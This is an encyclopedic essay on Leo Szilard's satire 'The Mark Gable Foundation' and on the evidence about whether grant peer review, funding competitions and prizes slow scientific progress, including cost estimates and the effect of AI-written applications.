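# Leo Szilard's "The Mark Gable Foundation" and the idea of slowing science on purpose

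## The story and the science bills it mocked

"The Mark Gable Foundation" is a short satirical story by the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard. It is dated 1948 and appeared with four of his other stories in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (Szilard, 1961). At a dinner party in the middle of the twenty-first century, a scientist from the twentieth century tells a very rich man that he could slow the progress of science by setting up a generous foundation, inviting researchers to apply for grants, and putting the best scientists on the committees that judge the applications. This advice takes up about a page of a longer and odder story. Critics of the way governments and charities fund research have cited the story as a description of what went wrong. More recently, people worried about artificial intelligence have treated it, half seriously, as a plan to follow.

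Szilard (1898–1964) had seen science move very fast. UC San Diego's *Leo Szilard Papers* (2005), the catalogue of the archive that holds his manuscripts, outlines his life. He grew up in Budapest, took a doctorate in physics in Berlin in 1922, and left for England when Hitler came to power. He conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases particles that set off further ones, on a London street corner in October 1933. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the possibility. By 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, about what a chain reaction might mean for national defence. He also pressed his colleagues to keep their fission results out of the journals. He worked in Chicago on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb,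 and in July 1945 circulated a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Hiroshima. After the war he gave much of his remaining energy to nuclear arms control and turned to biology, becoming a half-time professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago. In 1948 he was fifty and still new to the field.

### The plot

The narrator has cooled a rabbit to one degree centigrade, kept it there for a day and revived it. He wants to see the world in three hundred years, so he plans to "withdraw from life", as he calls the process, until 2260. The American Medical Association obtains an injunction on the ground that withdrawal is suicide. After a five-year legal battle, the Supreme Court upholds the injunction. His lawyer is delighted because the ruling establishes that a sleeper is not legally alive, so nobody can prosecute the narrator until he wakes, when the statute of limitations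 will protect him. The narrator then goes to sleep in secret.

His lawyers wake him after only ninety years. By then, withdrawal has gone from a fad to a government policy. Husbands and wives used it to outlive each other. A million cancer patients are asleep until someone finds a cure, as are half a million of their heirs, who did not want to lose their place in the order of generations. During a depression, Congress passed the Withdrawal Act of 2025, which paid for the unemployed to sleep through it, and twenty-five million of them are still in the public dormitories. A new government has since banned the practice. The lawyers asked a court whether the ban covered their client, but the court refused to hear the case because he was not legally alive, so they woke him to let him ask for himself.

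The city's mayor explains most of this in a televised interview and then takes him home to dinner. Nobody there has teeth. People eat from "chewing plates", which plug into the table and chew the food for them, and they consider natural teeth unhygienic. The mayor's daughter has just broken off her engagement because her friends teased her about her fiancé's teeth, although she loves him.

One of the guests is Mark Gable, who studied dentistry and is now the richest man in the United States. He donated sperm when he was twenty-four, and he has over a million children. Most wives in this society choose a donor from pictures in magazines and films. The mayor says there are fashions, and the thirty-five most popular donors account for more than seventy per cent of the "donated" children. Gable's sperm costs a thousand dollars a dose, though good stock is available for a hundred.

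Gable wants to spend his fortune on the happiness of mankind but does not know how. The narrator asks whether he plans to do anything for the advancement of science. Gable says no, explaining, "I believe scientific progress is too fast as it is." The narrator agrees with some fervour, suggests that Gable pay for the retardation of science instead, and describes a foundation that would do it. Gable asks him to stay and help set it up. The narrator accepts, intending to give the project a few years and then sleep through the rest of his three centuries.

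But if Gable drops the idea, the narrator would rather stay awake than face two hundred more years of progress, so he asks the mayor about a job. The mayor suggests that he become a donor for the export market, since he is over the legal age at home. The mayor also offers the narrator, who has feared dentists all his life, an appointment with the dental extractor who treated the mayor's own children. The story ends with the narrator's despair when he realizes that science cannot return him to the twentieth century.

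### The Gable scheme

Under the plan, called the Gable scheme here, the foundation has thirty million dollars a year, about what the mayor expects Gable's estate to go on earning for decades. Ten committees of twelve scientists each judge the applications, and the narrator wants the most active scientists taken out of the laboratory to fill the 120 seats. The very best in each field chair the committees at $50,000 a year each, or $0.5 million in total. About twenty prizes of $100,000 for the best papers of the year add another $2 million. That leaves $27.5 million for grants, nearly 92 per cent of the budget, which would make the foundation look unusually lean for a charity. This figure assumes that the ordinary members are unpaid and the office costs nothing to run, since the narrator sets no money aside for either.

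A young man with glasses asks why any of this would slow science down. The narrator thinks the answer is obvious and gives two reasons.

One way the foundation would slow science is by taking the best scientists out of their laboratories and putting them on committees to read applications. A hundred and twenty people are a small part of any large country's science, so losing them does serious damage only if a few exceptional researchers do a large share of the important work. The narrator assumes that they do, which was an easy assumption for scientists of Szilard's generation, who had watched a handful of people remake physics.

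The other is following fashion, and it affects everyone who needs money. Applicants must convince a committee, so they choose problems that the committee already considers promising and that are "pretty certain to lead to publishable results". Researchers who work on subjects considered interesting get grants, and the rest go without until they learn to choose those subjects too. In this account, the range of problems under study shrinks even if the committee members are excellent judges and the applicants are honest. Earlier in the story, fashion has already influenced which men father the country's children and led people to have their teeth removed.

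The narrator predicts that scientific output may rise sharply for a few years, because well-funded people will all be working on problems they can expect to solve. Then the obvious problems will run low, nobody will have done the unpromising work that might have opened up new ones, and science will "dry out" and turn into something like a parlour game. An early rise in the number of published papers would therefore fit the prediction. The narrator seems to forget this a moment later, when he assures Gable that they will be able to see "within a few years" whether the scheme works, even though by his own forecast it would appear to be helping science during those years.

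He never explains the prizes. Presumably they make scientists more likely to follow fashion, because a jury that picks the best papers of the year also tells everyone else what a good paper looks like.

### The bills in Congress

Szilard was mocking the National Science Foundation bills introduced in the Seventy-ninth and Eightieth Congresses. The narrator says Gable's lawyers will have no trouble with the charter, because any of those bills could serve as a model. The two Congresses sat from January 1945 to the end of 1948 and spent much of that time arguing over how the federal government should pay for science in peacetime.

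The war had shown what publicly funded research could achieve. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, proposed a permanent agency to support basic science in universities and train young scientists. Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill based on Bush's proposal, which would have given most of the control to a board of eminent people from outside government. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted an administrator answerable to the President, funding spread more widely across the country, and public ownership of inventions made with public money. A compromise bill passed the Senate in 1946 but died in the House.

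In 1947 Congress passed a bill much closer to Bush's wishes. The President would appoint twenty-four part-time members, the members would elect an executive committee of nine, and that committee would choose the director. Truman refused to sign it. He objected that the bill handed public money and national policy to people who were in effect private citizens, with the director two steps removed from the President. He also pointed out that some members would come from institutions that applied for grants. The act he signed in May 1950 kept a board of twenty-four but let the President appoint the director. The new foundation awarded its first research grants in 1952.

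The quarrel in Washington was about who should control the agency. Szilard's narrator says that *any* of the bills would do, Kilgore's as well as Magnuson's, which suggests that control hardly interested Szilard. He objected to an arrangement both camps accepted, in which scientists would apply to a central body for money and the body would choose among them. He knew the legislative process firsthand, having worked after Japan's surrender to defeat the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under military control.

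Szilard also uses the mayor's speeches to make a smaller joke about the bills' supporters, who had promised that research money would conquer disease. The mayor is chairman of the Senile Degeneration Research Fund and is sure that "ample funds" will reveal the condition's causes. Cancer is still incurable ninety years after the narrator fell asleep, but with all the money now available, the mayor expects a cure within a few years at most.

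The National Science Foundation did not yet exist in 1948, so the story is a forecast, based on the text of some bills and Szilard's sense of how scientists respond to incentives. Grant peer review, in which other scientists judge research proposals before money is awarded, did exist. The National Institutes of Health had set up panels for it in 1946, but the practice did not yet have much of a record. According to UC San Diego, contracts and grants from bodies such as the National Advisory Health Council and the Office of Naval Research later paid for much of Szilard's own biological work in the 1950s.

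### When Szilard wrote it

All of this rests on the date 1948, and the story's own calendar points to a later year. A man who plans to sleep for three hundred years and wake in 2260 must leave in 1960. Other details agree. Congress passed the Withdrawal Act of 2025 about twenty-five years before he wakes, which puts the dinner in about 2050, and ninety years before that is again 1960. The narrator also recalls that the Eighty-sixth Congress nearly outlawed withdrawal, and the real Eighty-sixth Congress sat from January 1959 to January 1961. (The fit is not perfect. The five-year court battle comes after that near miss, so he could hardly have gone to sleep before 1964.)

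Either Szilard set the story's opening a dozen years ahead when he wrote it in 1948, or he changed the dates when he prepared the book for the press. The archive supports the 1948 date but doesn't show which of these he did. UC San Diego lists a folder for the story, dated 1948, that contains a first version, a mimeograph master, mimeographed copies and a final copy. So a finished text existed that year, and Szilard had the means to circulate it. *Accession Processed in 1988*, a shorter UC San Diego inventory of the same papers, lists a draft under the 1961 book that is marked "Corrected first version" and dated 1960. Szilard was therefore revising something for the collection in the year the story assumes, although that draft may concern only the title story. Because the catalogue doesn't record the wording of the drafts, settling the question would require comparing the 1948 final copy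 with the printed text.

Even the mayor's complaint about "seventy-five years of Republican mismanagement" before the depression of 2025 does not help date the story. It puts the start of Republican rule in about 1950, which fits equally well with a writer in 1948 who expected Truman to lose that November's election and a writer in 1960 looking back on Eisenhower.

The passage about the foundation is easier to date. To show how to organise a grant agency, the narrator points to bills, and his list stops at the Congress that was sitting in 1948. A man writing in 1960 would naturally have pointed to the National Science Foundation, which had been awarding grants for eight years by then. Whatever changes Szilard made to the dates around the speech, he seems to have left the speech itself as he first wrote it.

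The story was probably not published until the book came out in 1961. The book's copyright page lists earlier printings for two of the other stories, "My Trial as a War Criminal" in 1949 and "Report on 'Grand Central Terminal'" in 1952, but none for this one. French and Italian editions of the book followed in 1962, German and Brazilian editions in 1963, and a Dutch edition in 1964.

### How far Szilard meant it

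The narrator has a motive that many people would share. He tells the mayor that he was "a little scared" of what two more centuries of rapid progress might bring, and that if Gable can stop science and give "the art of living" a chance to catch up, the world should be a livable place when he next wakes. Szilard, who had helped make the bomb possible, wrote this three years after Hiroshima, and it reads as at least partly serious.

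But little in the story supports him. The society that frightens him has put its ingenuity into chewing plates and an operation that lets people eat twice as much as they can digest, while cancer stays uncured. It lacks judgment, and the plan to stop science would not supply any. Even the man who wants science stopped ends the evening wishing science could do one more thing. Szilard was then building a new career in the laboratory, an odd choice for someone who seriously wanted research to halt.

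Szilard probably did mean the diagnosis. The speech about committees and fashion has almost no jokes, while the rest of the story is full of them. The archive holds a 1946 typescript entitled "Observations on the promotion of the progress of science", so he had also been thinking about the subject seriously. The act of 1950 uses almost the same words for its purpose, and the "retardation of scientific progress" that he offers Gable looks like a deliberate reversal of the phrase. In the title story of the same book, he imagines a research institute in Vienna that accepts practically every scientist who applies, comes to earn more from its patents than from government subsidies, and makes the discoveries behind five Nobel Prizes in a row. His own experience also gave him reason to believe the diagnosis. Rutherford, the leading man in the field, considered the problem of the chain reaction hopeless,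 and a committee he chaired would have been unlikely to fund work on it.

Szilard also had a habit of putting real proposals into comic form. A commemorative talk on his wit, which Weaire introduced in *Prescience and Conscience* and which was printed in 1998, traces the title story to his frustration that his ideas on the arms race were ignored. "If they cannot take it straight," Szilard said, "they will get it in fiction." But the talk describes "The Mark Gable Foundation" as a story in which Szilard faced his own mortality. It emphasizes the farewell party, where the guests feel that they are attending the narrator's funeral and he feels that he is attending theirs. That reading fits the opening and the last paragraph well, but it does not explain the foundation in the middle.

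In 1954 Szilard wrote "Security Risk", a satire on the anti-communist investigations of the time, and made himself a character in it. The narrator complains about him, "I never know when he is serious and when he is joking", and suspects that Szilard often does not know either.

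## The story as a criticism of research grants

Scientists who cite "The Mark Gable Foundation" seldom ask how far Szilard was joking. They quote the page about the foundation, leave out the chewing plates, and treat the speech as a fair account of how their own work is funded. Lawrence (2007) opened *The mismeasurement of science*, an attack on how universities and funders judge biologists, with the speech. Hamilton (2016), in *Deep Reads*, recommended the story to fellow geneticists and said he had found it through Lawrence's column. The story also appears in Wonkhe's *Redesigning the research system* (2024), a set of slides about reform.

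### What the critics added

Peter Lawrence, a developmental biologist at Cambridge, was angry that committees had come to rely on citation scores. These included the impact factor, which is the average number of citations a journal's articles receive in the two years after publication, and similar scores for individual scientists. He wrote that someone who wants a good score should "follow fashion and work in crowded halls", because a paper on a new subject interests few editors and has few people to cite it. Szilard had also warned that scientists would follow fashion, but Lawrence gave a new cause, the use of these scores. Lawrence wanted appointment committees to read the candidates' papers and listen to their lectures. That would take up even more of good scientists' time, which is how Szilard's narrator proposed to slow science.

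Two years later, in *Real Lives and White Lies in the Funding of Scientific Research*, Lawrence (2009) described a real researcher, whom he called K., who spent fourteen of eighteen months writing grant applications. K.'s technician and postdoctoral researcher both left for more secure jobs. Lawrence also recounted that when he wrote his own first application, after forty years in research, experienced colleagues told him to remove his admissions that the experiments might not work, invent a detailed programme, and leave out his best ideas in case competitors saw them. K. is a single case, picked because it was bad, but the advice to Lawrence shows how a committee can narrow research before it reads an application.

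In *Alternatives to Review by Peers*, Rustum Roy (1984), a materials scientist at Pennsylvania State University, had already tried to estimate the cost of the waste. His example was a programme that the US Department of Defense started in 1983 to buy research equipment for universities. It had $30 million a year, by coincidence the same sum that Szilard's narrator asks of Gable. The department invited every university to apply and received more than 2,200 proposals, for a total of $625 million. Roy allowed a month's work for each proposal, or nearly 200 years altogether. He doubled that for overheads, valued each year of work at $40,000, and concluded that handing out $30 million had cost about $16 million.

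The department had not asked scientific peers to judge these proposals, so nearly all of the cost came from the open invitation. Roy also disliked peer review, and preferred to let a strong programme manager choose or to share out money by formula. As a smaller reform, he suggested that reviewers weigh an applicant's past work at least as heavily as the promises. He recalled that a reviewer had marked down one of his university's proposals for leaving out its best-known professor, who had died more than two years earlier.

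### The Szilard point

Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, named this kind of waste the Szilard point in *Problems with peer review and alternatives* (1988). Daryl Chubin and Edward Hackett, two American scholars of science policy, independently came up with the same name in *Peerless Science* (1990). People have since used it loosely. Some mean the point at which applications, reviewing and paperwork take up more of a scientist's time than research does, and K. was well past that. The more useful meaning is the point at which competing for a grant costs as much as the grant is worth.

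Suppose that an application costs *c*, a fraction *s* of applications succeed, and a grant is worth *V*. Applicants write 1/*s* applications for every grant awarded, so each grant uses up *c*/*s*. The net gain, *V* − *c*/*s*, falls to zero at the Szilard point, where *s* = *c*/*V*. If an application costs a hundredth of what the grant is worth, this happens when one applicant in a hundred succeeds. The transaction cost is the share of the award that the competition uses up, *c*/(*sV*), which is 100 per cent at the Szilard point. (Strictly, *c* should include the time of reviewers and administrators.) By Roy's own figures, even the equipment programme he called a "fiasco" had a transaction cost of a little over 50 per cent, only about halfway to the Szilard point.

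Some grant competitions cost applicants as much as they award. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a private call for computer science projects that attracted 1,090 applications and funded two, with $120,000 in total. That is about $110 per application, so there was no net gain if each application took even a few hours of a researcher's paid time.

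Gerald Schweiger began his PhD at an Austrian institute where his colleagues could fund their research only by winning grants. In *Point of no returns*, a column for *Nature*, Schweiger (2025) warned that the cost of competing can exceed what the grants are worth, and that "when that happens, nobody wins". This is slightly exaggerated, because the people who get the grants still come out ahead, at the expense of everyone who applied and failed, as Schweiger and colleagues had pointed out the year before.

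The story contains none of this arithmetic. Szilard's narrator says that applicants must make a convincing case, but he never mentions how long that takes. He blames the slowdown only on scientists being diverted to committees and following fashion. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) quote the lines that name both causes but misread them as saying that scientists would spend all their time writing and reviewing applications and have none left for research.

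The two accounts lead to different predictions. If applications were taking up researchers' time, output should fall as soon as the foundation opened, but the narrator expects it to rise for a few years. A scheme that took very little effort to apply to could still push everyone towards the same safe problems, and one that wasted a lot of effort could fund unusual work. The effort spent on applications is therefore good evidence of whether grants are wasteful, but very weak evidence of whether Szilard was right.

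### What applying costs

Pollitt and colleagues made one of the largest attempts to measure that cost. They studied four schemes run by two British public funders, the Medical Research Council and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Between April 2022 and June 2023 they approached 12,617 applicants, reviewers and panel members, of whom 1,330 (11 per cent) replied. They asked how long people had spent on particular applications and used salary data to convert that time into money.

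The average application cost £24,445, about 3 per cent of the £849,030 requested. With 23 per cent of applications succeeding, the transaction cost came to 13 per cent. Applicants bore 89 per cent of it, reviewers 7 per cent and panel members 4 per cent. The four schemes ranged from 7 to 13 per cent, so an overall figure of 13 looks slightly high. Weighting the schemes by the money they awarded gives nearer 12, but the difference matters little. These schemes would reach the Szilard point, at the same cost per application, only if the success rate fell below 3 per cent.

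The 13 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain. Few people replied, so the sample may over-represent people with a grievance or under-represent the busiest. Respondents also estimated their own time from memory. The total leaves out the work of university research offices and the funders' running costs, which are around 3 per cent of the budget at their parent body. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be 100 per cent.

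Earlier estimates, which Pollitt and colleagues collected, mostly fall in the same region once they include applicants' time:

| Scheme | Transaction cost | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Four UK schemes, 2022–23 | 13% | Applicants, reviewers and panels |
| UK Research Councils, 2006 | 13% | Applicants, reviewers and the councils' own costs |
| Australian health research council, 2012 | 14% | Applicants' time only |
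| New Zealand's Marsden Fund | 20–35% | Applicants, reviewers and administration, by an unclear method |
| Several UK funders | About 5% | Funders' administration only |
| UK Research Excellence Framework, 2014 | 2.4% | Universities and funding bodies |
| UK Research Excellence Framework, 2021 | 3–4% | Universities and funding bodies |

Unlike grant reviewers, the Research Excellence Framework's panels assess research that universities have already done, and the results decide how much general funding each university receives. The exercise looks cheap beside grant competitions, which lends some support to Roy's preference for judging past work. But Lawrence had complained about "baroque research assessment exercises" as well as complex grant applications, and counted both as bureaucracy that grows at the expense of research.

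Ni and Nanan (2026), in *Australians are gambling too much time on grant applications*, report that the Australian health research council's Ideas scheme funded only 8.1 per cent of applications in 2025. An earlier study found a success rate of 20.5 per cent and estimated that Australian researchers lost about 400 years of work annually to failed applications. If an application still cost the same share of a grant as in 2012, the lower success rate would raise the 14 per cent in the table to about 35 per cent. Ni and Nanan also cite informal LinkedIn surveys in which researchers reported spending at least five to eight weeks on an application. At a success rate of 8.1 per cent, that comes to between one and two years of work for every grant awarded. A grant that pays a team for several years is still worth that much work, but a one-year fellowship would not be.

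The schemes that pass the Szilard point tend to be small, with a simple application form and wide appeal. Median Watch's *Funding schemes that cost more than they award* describes an Australian fellowship worth $25,000. If between 100 and 160 people each spent two days on the two-page application and short video, their time would cost $35,000 to $56,000 even at the minimum wage. Schweiger and colleagues estimate that a programme for women in science, which funded 6 of its 650 applicants, would reach the Szilard point if each applicant spent a week applying. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says a funder would do more for science by burning its money than by offering a hypothetical fellowship that pays for one year of research and takes 300 people a day each to apply for.

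People keep applying to such schemes, even though an applicant can expect to gain nothing when *s* = *c*/*V*, because their university usually pays for the time and a grant can make a career. One of Pollitt and colleagues' respondents had to submit at least one application a year as a condition of the job. The funder gets hundreds of applications without paying for them. Pollitt and colleagues also suspect a vicious circle, in which low success rates lead people to spend longer polishing their applications, which raises *c*.

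### The case for making scientists apply

Defenders of grant peer review can fairly object that the arithmetic counts all of this time as lost. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, applicants spent 14 per cent of their preparation time on background reading and preliminary analysis and another 14 per cent on designing the research. They would have had to do some of this work anyway. When asked about a list of possible benefits, 85 per cent said that applying helped them form new collaborations and 80 per cent said that it improved their thinking. Reviewers were even more positive, with 87 per cent saying they learned something relevant to their own research.

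These answers probably overstate the system's benefits, because respondents were choosing from a list of benefits. Only 63 applicants responded when the survey invited them to describe the benefits in their own words, and nearly half of those said there were none apart from the chance of funding. Schweiger and colleagues add that scientists can sharpen their ideas without competing, and might share them more freely if they were not rivals. Lawrence's advisers told him to keep his best ideas to himself, which seems to support this.

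The better defence of peer review is that somebody has to choose, and a public funder that turns down three applicants in four needs to give them, and the taxpayer, a reason. Published criteria and outside reviewers provide one, and they help researchers trust the result even when they lose. Roy's strong manager might choose as well or better, but would find it harder to prove. Smith (2006), in *Peer review*, lists its defects at length but also records the familiar comparison with democracy, as "the least worst we have".

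Replacing ordinary grants can also bring back the faults in Szilard's story, selection by committee and the pull of fashion, with less scrutiny. Bak-Coleman, who thinks ordinary grants are inefficient, is scathing about a new programme called Moonshots. The National Science Foundation, the agency whose founding bills Szilard mocked, is putting $17.25 million into it through an institute launched by a venture capitalist. A committee picks eight teams, gives each of them $250,000, and has them compete after six months for $10 million. Bak-Coleman thinks the permitted topics lean towards what industry wants.

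A transaction cost of 13 per cent is worth paying if reviewers pick projects that are at least 13 per cent more valuable than the ones that would have gone ahead without a competition. That is not an absurd hope, though Pollitt and colleagues did not try to measure the difference in value.

### Applications written with AI

AI writing tools weaken part of this defence. A researcher who leaves the drafting to them does less of the hard thinking that is supposed to make applying worthwhile. The tools also make applying easier, and funders already have more applications than they can comfortably handle.

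AI lowers *c* in the formula, which ought to move a scheme away from the Szilard point. But suppose it halves the work of applying and twice as many people apply for the same number of grants. Applicants would spend as much time in total as before, while reviewers would have twice as much to read. On Pollitt and colleagues' figures, the share of the cost that falls on reviewers and panels would rise from 11 per cent to about 20. More of the burden would fall on the scientists on the committees, the people Szilard was worried about.

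Reviewers' scores may also become less informative. A clear, careful application used to be some evidence that the applicant had those qualities. When anyone can produce one with AI in an afternoon, reviewers have to look for things that are harder to generate, such as existing data, established partners and early results. Some funders are trying AI too. The La Caixa Foundation in Spain has tested a system that removes outline proposals it predicts will fail, but Pollitt and colleagues know of no evaluation that focuses on the costs or savings of such experiments.

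Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, use two imagined proposals to show what can happen when reviewers favor readiness. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and would need a year just to assemble the data. Another wants to study a popular English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels keep doing so, the smaller language "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before".

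## Do grant committees slow science?

Imagined proposals can show how a committee might steer research towards safe subjects, but not how often this happens or how much harm it does. Researchers have since measured much of what Szilard's narrator took for granted. Whether committees slow science depends on whether they are compared with another way of handing out the same money or with no funding at all. The narrator merges the two comparisons. He describes faults that might make committees worse than another way of choosing, and then promises Gable that science will go more slowly than if Gable had kept his money.

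### Diversion to committees

Reviewing grant proposals takes a lot of time in total, but not much per reviewer. Schweiger and colleagues cite an evaluation of the UK research councils that put reviewers' work at about 192 person-years. Bendiscioli (2019) reports in *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* that 16,255 reviewers assessed 51,588 proposals for the National Science Foundation in 2015. They spent about 360 person-years, or roughly one working week each, not counting panel meetings. The German Research Foundation asked more than 14,900 people for 22,500 reviews in 2017, or about one and a half each.

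The Gable scheme would take a similar amount of time, but all of it from 120 leading scientists. Real funders spread the work across thousands of scientists of varying distinction, for whom a week a year is a nuisance but doesn't end their research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, uses over 25,000 reviewers a year for some 80,000 applications, according to *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* (Düzgüneş, 2024).

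The narrator's committees would take 120 leading scientists away from research, twelve from each field. The closest evidence on whether this would slow a field comes from deaths among leading scientists. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. That is a modest loss, and it fell on the people closest to those who died. The absence of twelve scientists would probably show in a small speciality, but it would be hard to detect in a field the size of molecular biology.

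Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later looked at whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living star. Committee members, by contrast, stop doing experiments but gain a say in who else may do them, so a field could lose their work without gaining the newcomers. If so, the narrator's plan would slow science more than paying the best scientists to retire, though nobody seems to have tested this.

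### Following fashion

For the narrator's second mechanism to work, committees have to mark down unusual proposals, and scientists have to notice and adjust.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues used a real grant competition at an American medical school to run an experiment on how reviewers score proposals. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease, and randomly assigned about 15 to each. The judges did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

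Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points on a ten-point scale. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score. Reviewers apparently like small advances on familiar work, which is close to what the narrator means by fashion.

The finding is less certain than its size suggests. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 scores, because full background information was available only for applicants from inside the university. It also depends on statistical adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and the layout of the proposal. Without any of these adjustments, the penalty shrinks to about a quarter of a point. Randomly assigning reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because an experimenter can't assign how novel a proposal is. Boudreau and colleagues also admit that very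 novel ideas may turn out worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

Random assignment does support the study's other main result, that reviewers scored proposals close to their own expertise about a point more harshly. This counts against the common suspicion that committee members favor work like their own.

Other studies also suggest that grant panels disfavor novel work. Veugelers and colleagues studied the European Research Council and found its panels biased against applicants with a history of very risky work. Schweiger and colleagues report that most of the bias came in the first round, when panel members have only a CV and a brief description. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a systematic review in which Guthrie and colleagues examined 105 studies and concluded that a bias against innovative work is the clearest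 documented effect of grant peer review.

Scientists don't always adjust their research to suit grant reviewers. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, but he spent most of his effort on it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

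Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with Capecchi's story, and wanted to know what less stubborn scientists do. They compared NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds biomedical scientists for about five years at a time. The institute usually renews their funding at least once and lets them change direction whenever they like. A typical NIH grant ran for three to five years and paid for a defined project. They compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. They dropped scientists with no plausible counterpart in the other group and weighted the rest to make the two groups alike.

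Appointment to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and nearly doubled the number in the top 1 per cent by citations. The difference appeared only after four or five years. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, and they moved further from their old subjects. When they also applied to the NIH, its panels gave them worse scores than the prize winners.

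This is good evidence that the terms of a grant affect how adventurous scientists are. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute uses committees too, so it isn't evidence against committees themselves. An elite jury picks the scientists and another reviews them, but the reviewers look at five papers and a short plan rather than a detailed project, and their first review is lenient. The size of the effect is uncertain. The Howard Hughes scientists had more money and published no more papers per dollar, and the jury may have picked people who were already about to do something bold.

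A study in Japan found that papers funded by competitive grants were more novel, on average, than papers paid for by block funding, the money that universities receive without a competition for each project. But Schweiger and colleagues note that this held for senior, high-status and male researchers, and reversed for junior, lower-status and female ones. The study was not designed to establish causes, and senior people may win grants because they already have unusual ideas. Still, it makes sense that an established professor can risk proposing something odd, while a newcomer has to look safe. Szilard's narrator expects everybody to learn to follow the fashion, but in Japan it may be mainly the people with the least standing who do.

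### Prizes

Real prizes give some idea of what Gable's would do. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) drew on more than 11,000 topics from 19 disciplines to compare topics associated with a prize with similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics had 40 per cent more papers, 37 per cent more newcomers and 47 per cent more star scientists. Extra research funding did not explain the growth, though the growth was stronger when the prize itself came with money.

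Prizes do seem to attract many scientists to the winning topics, including the sort the narrator would like to keep busy. Whether this is the fashion Szilard feared depends on what the newcomers would have done otherwise. A prize can be a sign that a topic is fruitful, and scientists are supposed to move towards fruitful topics. The move does harm if they leave better but less celebrated problems behind, and growth in the winning topics doesn't show whether they did. Prize juries may also be good at picking topics that were about to grow anyway.

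Gable's prizes would be riskier than most. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, point out that prizes suit problems where everyone knows roughly what success would look like. Their example is the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and awarded to Andrew Wiles in 1997. A prize for the "best scientific papers of the year" has no such target, so the jury has to decide what counts as success by its own taste.

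### More papers, but more progress?

The narrator forecasts a few years of rising output and then a drought. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes something like the rise in output. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by available measures, stayed constant or slowed.

Progress is much harder to count than papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan collect several rough measures. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s about as important as later ones, up to the 1980s, although far more people and money went into the later work. About 90 per cent of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes had been published within the previous twenty years, and by 2015 the share had fallen to about 50 per cent. Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate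 of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

The most disputed measure is disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, the average paper has become much less disruptive since 1945. Critics reply that citation habits have changed. The measure also has some odd results, such as not counting AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that some papers appear in the databases with no references, often by mistake, and that the formula gives these papers the highest possible score. Such records are more common among older papers, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues answer that the decline remains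 when they account for this.

Even if they are right, the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant while the total has grown. This is a disappointing fall in the return on effort, but it doesn't mean science has dried out. The narrator also expected science to dry out within a few years, but American science has had large-scale grant peer review since the 1940s, and its output kept rising for the rest of the century.

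It is also unclear whether grants are to blame. Easy discoveries may run out, although Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this explains much, because new fields keep opening up. They put more weight on the number of papers published. Scientists can't read them all, so they rely on work that is already famous and overlook papers that depart from it. Universities add to the problem by rewarding people for how much they publish. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite work by Rzhetsky and colleagues on biomedicine, where researchers increasingly experiment on molecules already known to be important. This looks much like the narrator's parlour game, but the pressure to publish could produce it even without grant committees.

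### Compared with no grants

Gable would be adding thirty million dollars a year to research rather than reforming an existing system. His scheme would slow science only if the harm from committees and fashion outweighed all the research the new money paid for. If committees made each of his dollars only half as productive as it could be, science would still move faster than before.

Scientists who already have salaries and ideas might drop those ideas to compete for grants from Gable's foundation. That worry was reasonable in 1948, when a good deal of research could go ahead without a large outside grant, but today many laboratories would close without one.

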